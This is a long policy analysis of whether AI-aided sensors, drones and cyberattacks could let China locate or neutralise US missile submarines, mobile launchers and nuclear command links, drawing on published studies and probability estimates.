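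American attack submarines face growing danger inside the chain. But missile submarines can stay away, because Beijing is less than 9,000 kilometres from Washington State, well within range of missiles launched from the American side of the Pacific.

### Searching the open ocean

US missile submarines can patrol across tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. China's own missile submarines have about 3 million square kilometres of nearby sea to hide in, by Stefanick's rough estimate. The standard formula for the chance of finding a moving submarine by random search is

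P = 1 − e^(−NWVt/A)

Here N is the number of searchers, W the width of the strip each one covers, V each searcher's speed, t the search time and A the area to be searched. When the searchers have swept a total area equal to A, P is only 63 percent, because the submarine can move into water they have already covered. Reaching 95 percent takes about three times as long.

Stefanick works through an example in which ten US attack submarines search those 3 million square kilometres for five missile submarines. They travel at 10 kilometres per hour, hear everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms and face no opposition. The US Navy also knows which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in. The chance that they have found all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180 days.

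The same method gives a rough idea of China's task. If 20 Chinese attack submarines with the same flawless sonar searched 30 million square kilometres, they would need 312 days to sweep an area of that size once, and about two and a half years to have a 95 percent chance of finding a given boat. Over an average American patrol of 77 days, they would have a 22 percent chance of finding a given boat and about a one in 200,000 chance of finding all eight.

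Using many more searchers could change this, so some analysts worry about drones. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of uncrewed vessels could one day make the US missile submarine fleet vulnerable. If China had 2,000 drones that searched as well as the submarines in the example, they would sweep the area in about three days. But drones have less room for hydrophones and less power for computing. If each could hear a submarine only within one kilometre, one sweep would take 31 days, and reaching 95 percent would take more than 90 days.

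A drone that found a submarine would have to stay with it. Few drones have the energy to follow a submarine for weeks, so another would have to take over at a place nobody could predict. Stefanick assumes that a drone can call for a replacement over at most 10 kilometres, which is generous for a drone trying not to be heard. Drones would therefore have to wait at 10-kilometre intervals across the patrol area. Covering even 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

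A drone could call for a replacement from much further away by sending up a radio buoy, which would allow a smaller fleet. But the transmission might reveal the drone, and a replacement 200 kilometres away would need almost 11 hours to arrive at 10 knots. Small nuclear reactors would let drones stay out longer, but these drones would need much the same quieting as a crewed submarine, and Stefanick expects them to cost almost as much.

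China might be able to afford a fleet like this. At $1 million per drone, which would be cheap for a machine that had to stay at sea for months, 100,000 drones would cost $100 billion. But China could not build and deploy them in secret, and the United States would have years to prepare decoys, jamming and ways to disable them.

### Following submarines out of port

China could avoid searching the open ocean by detecting each submarine as it leaves port and tracking it from there. Satellites can see the submarines when they are on the surface or at their two bases, in Washington State and Georgia. Those based in Washington State reach the Pacific through the Strait of Juan de Fuca. With eight to ten submarines at sea for 77 days each, one leaves about every eight to ten days. This is the most plausible way for China to locate the whole fleet, but it is still very difficult.

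A submarine trailing another has to stay close without being detected. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the trailing submarine must keep changing course to work out where its target is. It needs to be quieter than the target, or at least able to move faster without being heard. Chinese submarines have no such advantage over the Ohio class. Modern missile submarines are so hard to hear that two of them, the British *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

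Even a skilled follower would sometimes lose contact. Suppose China began tracking every submarine as it left port and had a 95 percent chance of keeping contact with each one through any given week. On a typical day, eight submarines at different stages of their patrols would have been at sea for a combined total of about 44 weeks. The chance that China was still tracking all eight would be 0.95^44, or about 10 percent.

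China would also need many more nuclear-powered attack submarines, since diesel-electric boats lack the endurance to trail missile submarines. It has more than 60 submarines, but around 48 are diesel-electric and six carry nuclear missiles, which leaves perhaps ten nuclear-powered attack submarines. Trailing eight US boats might take 24 of them if, for each one on station, two others were in transit or under repair. China could build that many in time. Erickson reports that China's submarine yards are much larger than those in the United States and that its next attack submarine may approach the performance of an improved version of Russia's Akula class. That would make it much quieter than today's Chinese boats, though still probably noisier than an Ohio-class submarine.

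These submarines would first have to leave China's near seas through straits that the United States and Japan watch. A Chinese study of the 250-kilometre-wide Miyako Strait, northeast of Taiwan, estimated that a US seabed array could detect a slow Chinese submarine 5 to 63 kilometres away and a fast one 50 to 90 kilometres away.

The new 40-metre drones might get through undetected more easily, but the voyage from the South China Sea to Washington State is more than 10,000 kilometres. A drone with the claimed range would have about 8,000 kilometres left when it arrived. If it did not return, that would be enough for 36 days at 5 knots, less than half a patrol. The sea route to Georgia, around Africa or South America, is longer than the drone's full range, so a ship would have to refuel or carry it.

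### How the defender can respond

The US Navy has several ways to deal with a follower. Armed escorts accompany missile submarines between port and the place where they dive. Attack submarines and aircraft can then search the water behind a departing missile submarine, which is called delousing. The missile submarine can also lead a follower past sensors on the seabed. In peacetime the Navy could not simply sink a Chinese submarine in international waters, but it could follow it, ping it repeatedly with active sonar and warn the missile submarine to go another way.

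Waiting near an American base is risky for the same reason. The longer an intruder waits, the more likely the defender's sensors are to find it. If US sensors find intruders at three times the rate that intruders find missile submarines, the US Navy has a 75 percent chance of detecting the other side first. It can improve those odds by adding sensors. In 1972 the CIA judged that the Soviet Navy probably considered trailing Western missile submarines a "risky and unworkable scheme", partly because of delousing.

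China could try to plant a beacon on a submarine's hull instead. But the US Navy could also hear any signal strong enough for China to hear, and robots can inspect hulls before boats leave. Mines are a more serious danger. Drones could lay them near the bases, and Stefanick thinks that navies underestimate what mines could do in a long war. The Navy can look for them by repeatedly mapping the seabed and checking for new objects. Mines would threaten boats sent to sea in a crisis, but not those already on patrol.

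Decoys are cheap by comparison. An underwater loudspeaker can play a recording of a submarine, and every convincing decoy gives the hunter something else to investigate. AI could produce more varied imitations, which Stefanick considers an improvement but not a revolutionary one, since simple recordings already work.

All this supports his main argument, that new sensors and drones will help a navy protect submarines near its own coast sooner than they help a distant navy hunt them. The defender can run cables and power to its sensors, repair them, use active sonar freely and send aircraft to check each contact. It can also train AI on years of recordings from the same waters, knowing which of its own vessels were there at the time. A drone with barely enough range to reach Washington State from China could patrol there for months if the US Navy launched it nearby.

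The argument fits China and Russia best because they keep their missile submarines in defended seas close to home. American submarines rely more on distance and silence. If those protections began to fail, the Navy would have to start guarding its missile submarines near its own coasts, which would be a large change in how it operates. Stefanick nevertheless considers US missile submarines at sea "essentially invulnerable now" and expects them to remain so for at least 20 years.

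Bradbury and colleagues' warning about transparent oceans concerns the 2050s, so it could also be correct. Stefanick's forecast assumes that the United States and China improve their technology at roughly the same pace. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a sudden breakthrough might give one side an advantage until the other could respond.

### What the United States did in the Cold War

The US Navy once did much of what China would need to do. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000), a history of Cold War anti-submarine warfare, says the first Soviet nuclear submarines were loud. In July 1962 an American seabed array near Barbados picked up the sound of one crossing the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, thousands of kilometres away. Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines carrying them had to pass through gaps like this to threaten the United States.

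From the early 1960s, satellites could also spot Soviet submarines preparing to leave port, according to the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I*. Seabed arrays then picked them up on their way out and guided American attack submarines toward them. If an attack submarine lost its target, the arrays and patrol aircraft could often find it again. Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* recounts that in 1978 the USS *Batfish* trailed a Soviet missile submarine during 77 days under water, apparently without the Soviet crew noticing. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

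The system still had gaps. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, five Soviet submarines crossed the Atlantic before American forces detected them. The advantage also faded as the Soviet Navy acquired missiles with a range of around 4,000 miles, which let its submarines stay closer to home. By the mid-1980s it had its first truly quiet nuclear submarines.

China has almost none of the advantages the US Navy had in tracking Soviet submarines. American submarines are quiet and do not have to pass through straits controlled by China's friends. The United States had listening stations in allied countries including Britain, Iceland, Norway and Japan, but China has no comparable allies around the eastern Pacific or the North Atlantic. The Soviet Union normally kept only a small part of its submarine fleet at sea. The United States kept more than half of its missile submarine force at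 sea continuously, as the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* notes, and still does.

This history also gives reasons for caution. In 1961 American seabed arrays tracked the USS *George Washington*, the first US missile submarine, across the Atlantic. The Navy learned how loud its boats were by hunting them, and made later ones much quieter. In 1968 the Pentagon's head of research proposed a separate programme to keep missile submarines survivable against future threats (Holmboe, 1992). Work like this is the best protection against a detection method that China discovers first, because without it the United States might not know that its submarines could be found. The Soviets learned partly from spies in the US Navy that American submarines were trailing theirs.

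### Destroying the whole fleet

Suppose China overcame all these problems and could destroy any one missile submarine with 90 percent probability. If the result for each boat were independent, the chance of destroying all eight would be 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. With ten boats at sea, it would be 35 percent. In either case, it is more likely than not that at least one boat would survive, with about 90 warheads. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all eight, China would need a 98.7 percent chance of destroying each one.

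Even 90 percent is a demanding assumption. China would have to find each boat, keep track of it, get the order to the attacker in time and sink the boat. If each of those four steps worked 95 percent of the time, the chance of success would be 81 percent for one boat and about 19 percent for all eight.

The attacks might not succeed or fail independently, because they would all rely on the same sensors and software. In the extreme case, the system would work against all the boats or none. If it had a 90 percent chance of working, China would have a 10 percent chance of facing all eight boats and some 720 warheads. Chinese leaders would also have trouble knowing the true odds, because they could practise following American submarines but could not rehearse sinking them.

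To have a chance of escaping retaliation, China would need to attack all the boats within minutes of each other and coordinate the timing with its strike on the silos. Sinking the boats one at a time over several weeks would require fewer hunters, but hydrophones can detect an underwater explosion across an ocean. After the first loss, the Navy could send more boats to sea and move those already there, and the president might treat the loss as the start of a nuclear war.

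Sinking every US missile submarine at once would be hard to coordinate. On Chinese submarines, a committee led by the political officer makes the major decisions in peacetime, and Erickson thinks this could cause delays at critical moments in a war. Very low-frequency radio can carry a short order to submarines just below the surface, but a submarine that answered by radio would risk revealing itself. China's leaders would probably have to order the attack without knowing whether every trailing submarine still had contact with its target.

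## Finding mobile missiles, and whose forces that endangers

A missile on a truck is much easier to find than a submarine because it moves on roads, where satellites can see it and radar can detect it as it would any other large vehicle. If AI makes hidden nuclear forces findable, it will probably expose mobile missiles first. But the United States, unlike China and Russia, has no land-based mobile nuclear missiles, so better tracking of launchers would threaten Beijing's ability to retaliate but barely affect Washington's. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, even pimpale, who thinks AI could make a disarming strike practical, accepts that a Chinese attack on the United States could ignore the problem of finding mobile missiles.

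The nearest American equivalent of a mobile missile is a bomber that has flown to an unfamiliar airfield to avoid attack. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, list dispersed bombers and mobile command posts among the forces that constant satellite surveillance could expose. Ordinary cameras would not be enough. Using a year of hourly weather data, they found that two US submarine bases and two bomber bases were all in daylight and without much cloud at the same moment less than 1 percent of the time. Radar would do better, and China launched more than 400 satellites in the two years before they wrote. But the bombers carry only about 300 of the deployed US warheads, and losing them would not affect the submarines.

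Better tracking of mobile missiles endangers China's forces more than US forces. At least 100 of China's intercontinental missile launchers are trucks, and they matter most if a US attack destroys nearly all the silos. In peacetime China keeps the trucks in garrisons, so a surprise attack could destroy them there without any tracking. Tracking becomes important in a crisis, once the trucks have left for tunnels and remote sites.

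### How a search would work

Years before any crisis, the attacker's intelligence agencies begin locating garrisons and shelters, learning the missile units' patrol routes and habits, and mapping how the units communicate. In wartime, one set of sensors watches large areas for possible launchers, and a second set examines them more closely.

Radar satellites are the best tool for the wide search, because they work at night and through cloud and can legally pass over any country. Until fairly recently they could not image moving vehicles. A moving truck slightly changes the frequency of the radar echo, but the satellite's own motion changes it far more, because a truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour has only about 0.2 percent of the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Software can now separate the two effects, and a Canadian satellite launched in the 2000s could detect cars moving as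 slowly as 8 kilometres per hour.

Other sensors fill some of the gaps. Radar looks sideways and may miss valleys that cameras can look straight down into, but cameras get usable pictures over land only about 30 percent of the time. Several satellites that pick up the same radio transmission can locate its source. Drones can stay over an area for hours, but they can't do this over China in peacetime, and Chinese air defences would shoot at them in a war. Agents could also hide cameras or microphones beside roads, but a patrol that found one would search for the rest.

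AI would mainly help by searching the images, since no team of analysts could inspect every truck in a country several times an hour. It can also join separate sightings into a track and learn where a unit tends to go from its past exercises. The US military has funded research on using machine learning to spot missile launch preparations in North Korea and elsewhere. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, agree that such tools could in principle help find launchers, but stress that a disarming strike needs their locations in real time. A commander can also make a unit's movements harder to predict by choosing its next site at random.

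### The case that concealment is failing

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) made the most influential argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. Countries have protected their weapons by hardening or hiding them, and Lieber and Press argue that computers are undermining both methods.

The half of the argument about accuracy is better documented. They calculate that the best US submarine-launched warhead had a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 percent chance by 2017, allowing for missiles that fail. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance, firing two at each of China's 368 silos for intercontinental missiles would leave about 15 missiles, assuming every silo was full. The earlier example assumed a 67 percent chance and left about 40 missiles.

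Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads. Lieber and Press simulated attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. Ten 455-kiloton warheads detonated at ground level killed millions of people across the peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs detonated in the air had a similar chance of destroying the sites, but produced so little fallout that few people away from the sites died. Smaller warheads could also be used against the hardened shelters where missile launchers wait. A leader might find such an attack easier to order, although any launcher that had already left its shelter would survive.

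Finding those launchers is the harder part. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's short version of the argument for policymakers, the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Sensors have improved a great deal since then. Civilian radar satellites can scan a strip about 150 kilometres wide for truck-sized moving vehicles, wide enough to cover the roads within about two hours' drive of a garrison. In one pass over North Korea, a satellite could scan up to twelve squares of 150 by 150 kilometres and cover all the country's roads more than once.

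Lieber and Press estimate that a radar satellite would pass about every 24 minutes. At 60 kilometres per hour, a launcher could be up to 24 kilometres away by the next pass, somewhere in a circle of about 1,800 square kilometres. It might also be inside a tunnel. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew with a timetable can drive during the gaps and take shelter before each pass. Producing that timetable does not require an advanced space programme. Scott LaFoy built a small computer program to make this point about North Korea (*SinpoSatBot Post Mortem*). Lieber and Press acknowledge this problem and note that mountains can also block a satellite's view.

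Lieber and Press chose North Korea because it is small. Twelve of those squares cover 270,000 square kilometres, more than twice the area of North Korea but less than 3 percent of China. Because the launchers start from known garrisons, the United States would not have to watch all of China, but it would have to watch many widely separated regions at once. China also has considerable resources, and Lieber and Press say that arsenals are not becoming equally vulnerable and that countries with such resources can still protect theirs.

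### The price of watching all the time

More satellites would shorten the time between passes. If one passed every five minutes, a launcher could travel only 5 kilometres before the next, and a crew that had to hide from each one would hardly move.

Cost used to rule out finding mobile missiles with radar satellites. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of a system of 21 large radar satellites. The system would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area in fine detail only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each.

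Radar satellites are now much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, and they can show details as small as 25 centimetres. But each covers ground about a hundred times more slowly than the large satellites in the 2007 study, so matching the total coverage of 88 large ones would take about 8,800 small ones. At ICEYE's prices, those would cost $44 billion to $88 billion before launch, so the saving is smaller than the price of one satellite suggests. Mass production should lower the cost, and many small satellites would also pass overhead more often. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

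The United States is already working on satellites to track moving vehicles, with the first launches planned for 2028, according to Pimpale. Pimpale thinks a country could build a system to follow trucks continuously without AI. That seems right for seeing trucks, but knowing which ones carry missiles is a different problem.

### A thousand innocent trucks

*AI and ISR*, an essay on an online forum, underestimates how many other vehicles look like missile launchers when it claims that finding a launcher increasingly requires only enough compute and sensors. Suppose that 100 launchers are driving among 100,000 similar trucks, and that an AI classifier recognizes 99 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other trucks. It will report 99 launchers and about 1,000 ordinary trucks, so fewer than one in ten of its reports will be correct.

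As in the search for submarines, a second, independent sensor would help. If it were as accurate as the first, both would flag about 98 launchers and 10 trucks, and an attacker might hit all of them. But the two sensors are likely to make similar errors. A truck that looks like a launcher on one radar will probably look like one on another, particularly if the Chinese military built it as a decoy.

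The number of vehicles the classifier has to check matters as much as its accuracy. Fetter and Sankaran note that an error rate of 0.01 percent could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. In the example of 100,000 trucks, the same error rate would produce ten false targets in total. An attacker who could limit the search to a few remote roads near a garrison would have a far easier task than one who had lost track of the launchers in ordinary traffic.

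The attacker could therefore try to follow each launcher from the moment it leaves its garrison. Satellites passing every 24 minutes could look for it 60 times a day. If each pass had a 98 percent chance of re-identifying the launcher, the chance of still following it after a day would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 percent, so the attacker would lose about 70 of every 100 launchers. Continuous coverage would greatly improve these odds because it would leave no gaps in which the attacker could confuse two trucks, except where the road entered a tunnel.

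Accuracy measured in testing may also be misleading. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program that learned to recognize missiles from images taken at a slant. When testers gave it images from almost directly overhead, showing several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Software has improved since then, but China would save its best tricks for a war, so the attacker could not test its system against them beforehand and would have no time to correct it once the war began. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that small deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misidentify it with high confidence. As of 2024, researchers had found defences against particular versions of this trick, but no general one.

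### Hitting a launcher that moves

Even if an attacker locates a mobile launcher correctly, the launcher can move during the 20 to 40 minutes a missile takes to arrive. Suppose a launcher is driving along a single road at 60 kilometres per hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres. If the attacker fires at the moment of the sighting and the missile takes half an hour, the launcher could be anywhere on a 60-kilometre stretch of road. The attacker would need six warheads to cover it. If the sighting is already 24 minutes old, the stretch grows to 108 kilometres and the attacker needs 11 warheads.

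This agrees with Fetter and Sankaran's estimate of several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road. If the launcher can choose among several roads or drive across country, they estimate at least several dozen. The table applies these figures to 100 Chinese launchers, counting "several dozen" as 36.

| Situation | Warheads per launcher | Warheads for 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| One road, fresh sighting | 6 | 600 |
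| One road, sighting 24 minutes old | 11 | 1,100 |
| Several roads or open country | 36 | 3,600 |

The United States has a total stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, including about 1,670 deployed strategic warheads. It would need more than 700 to attack China's silos, and every false target would use up more. At six warheads per contact, attacking all 1,099 contacts from the classifier example would take about 6,600.

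One way to hit a launcher that has moved is to send new coordinates to the missile in flight. The United States has avoided doing this with its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the link or divert the warhead. Current warheads also cannot change course once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. The United States could build weapons that can, and the technology for steering a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere dates from the 1970s. But it would need a large number of them, and a launcher that reached a tunnel would still be hard to destroy.

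### How the launchers can hide

China can also make its launchers harder to find, often for much less than the sensors cost. pimpale thinks China could put several such measures in place within months.

| Sensor | How to defeat it | Difficulty for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellite | Tunnels of fine metal mesh over roads, jamming, decoy launchers | Mesh blocks phone signals on public roads; jammers reveal their own position |
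| Camera satellite | Cloth over the mesh, movement at night or under cloud | Covered roads are awkward for other traffic |
| Laser that detects exhaust gas | Sealed tunnels, electric power | Expensive new roads and vehicles |
| Radio interception | Landlines, very short transmissions, false transmitters | Crews still have to receive their orders |

pimpale acknowledges that picking out one truck's exhaust from orbit would require further research on more powerful lasers and more sensitive detectors. Radio decoys would be simpler and cheaper than sealed tunnels. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to make false transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and think a country could deploy hundreds of false transmitters for each real one.

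A defender can also disguise a launcher as an ordinary vehicle instead of building decoys that look like launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a small intercontinental missile that would ride in a vehicle that looked identical to a common lorry and weighed about the same. Analysts could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary lorries on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite photographs. China's launchers are much more distinctive, and disguising them this way would require a smaller missile.

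China could also attack the satellites. That would work against a network of a few large satellites, but a network of thousands could lose many and keep working, and the United States could launch replacements dozens at a time. Jamming from the ground looks more practical, but it would reveal roughly where the missiles are, so China would also have to jam many places where it has none.

pimpale nevertheless thinks that launcher tracking would probably succeed. A country with much better AI could develop new sensors faster than its rival could hide from them, and a secret system would have its best chance before the rival knew it had to hide. The defender might end up with launchers that never leave a few hundred miles of sealed tunnel. They could be hard to destroy, but they would have lost the cheapness and freedom of movement that made trucks attractive in the first place. This is the strongest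 part of the argument, because it does not require tracking to work perfectly. It is weaker on secrecy. Thousands of radar satellites send out signals that China can detect, and China already has enough reason to suspect American tracking that this may be one motive for its new silos.

Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable country should be able to counter persistent surveillance with camouflage, concealment and deception. They are less sure that governments will consider these measures enough, and think some may also build more weapons. Chinese leaders could worry that the United States can find their launchers even without proof that it can.

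### Would both sides become visible together?

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, argued in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that commercial satellites were already beginning to make Russian and Chinese mobile missiles harder to hide. She expected the major nuclear powers to lose the ability to hide their retaliatory forces at about the same time, within 20 or 25 years, because they were all racing for the same sensors and AI tools and none would stay far ahead for long.

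She thinks it would still be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to hit many moving launchers in a disarming strike. She also calls it far-fetched that scattered forces could all attack at exactly the right moment. But she worries that governments would have to plan for the threat anyway and might put every weapon on high alert. She suggests that they negotiate instead, perhaps starting with a promise not to target one another's retaliatory forces. Such a promise would be hard to verify, since a satellite that counts launchers for an arms treaty can also help target them.

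Gottemoeller's forecast is weakest on timing. Missile trucks and submarines are unlikely to become visible at the same time, because detecting them depends on different physics. She was long sceptical that anyone would make the oceans transparent, until quantum sensing made her wonder. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that even with quantum sensors that could detect a submarine five kilometres away, a daily scan of the waters where US missile submarines can patrol would take 10,000 drone aircraft flying continuously. Tracking trucks from orbit only requires building more of the satellites that companies already sell. For some years at least, China's mobile missiles will probably become less safe while American submarines stay hidden.

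### If American missiles went on the road

The United States could have the same weakness if it deployed mobile missiles of its own. The bipartisan commission that reported in 2023 wanted the government to consider putting some future land-based missiles on trucks, so that an attacker could not destroy them all in their silos. The risk that AI could help an attacker track the trucks is an argument against this, though not a decisive one.

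If the Air Force kept the trucks on military land, China could attack the whole area instead of tracking them. If each warhead covers 79 square kilometres, as before, covering a reservation of 10,000 square kilometres would take about 130 warheads, or somewhat more to allow for overlap. Destroying 50 launchers this way would not take many more warheads than the 100 needed to put two on each of 50 silos.

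The launchers would be much safer on public highways, where the many other large trucks would cause false alarms for China. But Americans would probably object to sharing roads with nuclear missiles, and some would film them. pimpale suggests finding launchers on shared roads by collecting dashboard camera footage through social media or hacking, which would be easier in the United States than in China.

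The United States has looked for a compromise before. Around 1980 it planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that an enemy would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles, but it later abandoned the plan. Such a scheme works only if the enemy doesn't know which shelters are full. A sensor that could detect which ones held missiles would cut the number of targets from 4,600 to 200, so better tracking would harm this plan more than it would harm launchers that keep moving.

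Fifty mobile missiles with one warhead each would also add little to the roughly 720 warheads on submarines at sea, and many of the missiles would probably be in garrisons in peacetime. Their main value would be as insurance. Lieber and Press recommend keeping different kinds of retaliatory forces in case an adversary makes a breakthrough against one of them, and a discovery that exposed submarines would not help an adversary find mobile missiles in Wyoming.

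## Blocking retaliation through command networks and missile defense

A submarine that survives an attack still needs an order to fire, and its warheads still have to reach their targets. If China could not find the submarines, it might try to block the order or intercept the missiles. AI could help with both by finding flaws in the command network's software and by telling real warheads from decoys.

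### How a launch order travels

Only the president can order a US nuclear launch. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the sensors, command posts and radio links that would inform and carry out that decision. Infrared satellites would probably detect an attack first, from the heat of the missiles' engines. Radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the continental United States would then pick up the warheads in flight. US practice calls for two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, because one kind alone is more likely to be wrong. After conferring with advisers, the president would choose an option and confirm it with a code. The Pentagon's command centre would then send the forces a short encrypted message by several routes at once.

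| Task | Usual means | Other means |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | Infrared satellites | Ground radars |
| Commanding the forces | Pentagon command centre | Bunker at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania, E-4B aircraft |
| Reaching the silos | Underground launch control centres | E-6B aircraft, which can launch the missiles by radio |
| Reaching submarines | Very-low-frequency radio from shore, satellites | Very-low-frequency radio from E-6B aircraft |

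A missile submarine receives its order by very-low-frequency radio, which can reach it without its surfacing. Transmitting at these frequencies requires a very large antenna, so the E-6B aircraft trails a long wire.

Killing the president would not necessarily prevent retaliation. If the command centres on the ground stopped working, a general or admiral on an airborne command post could direct nuclear operations under secret rules. The US may also have mobile command posts on land, but the government has published very little about them.

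The aircraft are a weak point because they need runways, fuel and safe airspace, and the E-4Bs are ageing Boeing 747s. The submarines also depend on receiving a launch order. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if all contact is lost, but Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. If they don't, permanently blocking their communications would protect China almost as well as sinking them.

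### What modernization exposes

Much of the present network dates from the Cold War. Its analogue equipment is slow and hard to maintain, but it offers a hacker little to attack. The United States is now replacing it with digital systems. Hays sees growing risk where old and new equipment connect, and the parts that will depend most on new software include:

- the ground systems that process data from warning satellites
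- the satellites and terminals that carry orders to the forces
- the communications equipment on command aircraft

The new satellites illustrate the trade-off. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called the large warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is adding many smaller ones in several orbits, which as a group will be much harder to destroy. But a larger network has more software and more suppliers, and some of it may be commercial. Satellites that may contribute to nuclear warning are going into service faster than officials can decide how to certify them. Certification is the formal check that a nuclear command system does exactly what it should.

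Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and that a "staggering" number of other military networks feed or could feed into them. Shanahan worries mainly about bad information reaching leaders. An intruder in one of these outer networks could distort what the president sees, but would still be far from able to stop a radio message to a submarine.

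### Delaying an order and blocking it

AI can search code for flaws much faster than human experts, so a Chinese attacker could prepare attacks on many more systems at once. To exploit a flaw, however, the attacker also needs to know what software the system runs and get into a network that may have no connection to the internet, and the flaw must remain unfixed until the day of the attack. The United States has the source code for its own systems and can search it with similar tools first. Installing the fixes may take longer, since any change to a certified nuclear system needs careful checking. If China had a large AI lead, it might also find flaws that American tools had missed.

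A successful attack could seriously delay a US response. Leaders might lose their conference lines or see contradictory sensor reports. Shanahan suggests that an enemy could also fake audio or video of senior officials. pimpale estimates that missiles fired from near the US coast or from orbit could hit inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. Cyberattacks could widen that gap. The United States might lose its silo missiles and any bombers still on the ground because of the delay, but its submarines could wait for days or weeks.

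To prevent retaliation altogether, China would have to block every route that a launch order could take and keep them all blocked. Suppose there are four independent routes and China has a 90 percent chance of blocking each. It would have about a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of blocking all four, so the order would get through at once about a third of the time. Even if China then had a 99 percent chance of keeping every route blocked through any given hour, it would have only a 48 percent chance of doing so for three days. During that time, American crews would be repairing equipment and trying other transmitters, and they would need to get only one short message through.

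This example could be too favorable to the United States. Physical attacks do more lasting damage than software faults, and the surviving aircraft would eventually run short of fuel and runways. The routes may also be less independent than they look. Hays describes a move toward one integrated system, and if several routes came to share the same software, a single flaw could disable them all. That is a good reason to keep at least one route to the submarines on simple, separate equipment. Hays recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed.

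Chinese leaders would also struggle to know whether they had blocked the launch orders. They could not rehearse the attack on the real network, and a submarine that received its order would not need to acknowledge it. They might not learn that an order had got through until the missiles appeared. AI-discovered flaws therefore make delay and confusion considerably more likely, but they are a poor reason to expect that a nuclear first strike would go unanswered.

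China's own forces may be more exposed to this kind of attack. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites research suggesting that nuclear orders would most likely pass straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units. China has fallback command posts underground, on vehicles and in aircraft. But it keeps most of its warheads in storage, so its commanders would have to exchange many messages before the missiles were ready to receive a launch order.

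### What China has built against missiles

China has announced at least six successful tests of ground-based interceptors against missiles in midcourse, the part of the flight when a warhead coasts through space. *China tests its missile interception equipment* (DefenceTalk, 2021) lists tests in 2010, 2013, 2014, 2018 and 2021, and *China claims another success in midcourse ballistic missile interception test* (Liu) reports a later one. In *What China's Missile Intercept Test Means*, Li (2013) cautioned that the second test did not mean China had decided to build a national missile defence. *China says latest anti-ballistic missile test 'achieved objective'* (Wang) later cited military analysts who thought China had probably already deployed the midcourse system.

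China's best-known interceptor is the HQ-19. According to the defence publisher Janes, the Pentagon reported in 2020 that China had tested it against missiles with a range of about 3,000 kilometres. A warhead on such a missile travels at about 5 kilometres per second. One fired from 10,000 kilometres away travels at about 7, which would leave the interceptor less time to react and less room for error. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that the HQ-19 can also hit hypersonic gliders.

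NextGenDefense reports that a larger interceptor, the HQ-29, appeared in rehearsals for a military parade, with two missiles on each launch vehicle. United24 Media's *New Footage Reveals China's Advanced HQ-29 Missile System* describes a film of at least eight launchers and 16 interceptors travelling by rail, and says that China claims the system can stop intercontinental missiles. That claim is difficult to check because, as Janes notes, very little public information about Chinese interceptors can be verified. China may have many more interceptors than the film shows, but if 16 each destroyed one of 80 incoming warheads, 64 would still get through.

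### Interceptors in orbit

In late October 2026 China tried to shoot down a missile with a projectile fired from a satellite, the first publicly known test of its kind. The satellite, Shiyan-33, is about the size of an SUV and had been in orbit since March, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit. The satellite's path lined up with a reported missile launch from Taiyuan on 31 October, but nobody has confirmed a connection (Trevithick's *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (2026)). On 5 December Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, confirmed that China had used a space-based weapon and said it had tried to mask the test by launching a surface-to-air missile at the same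 time (AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026)).

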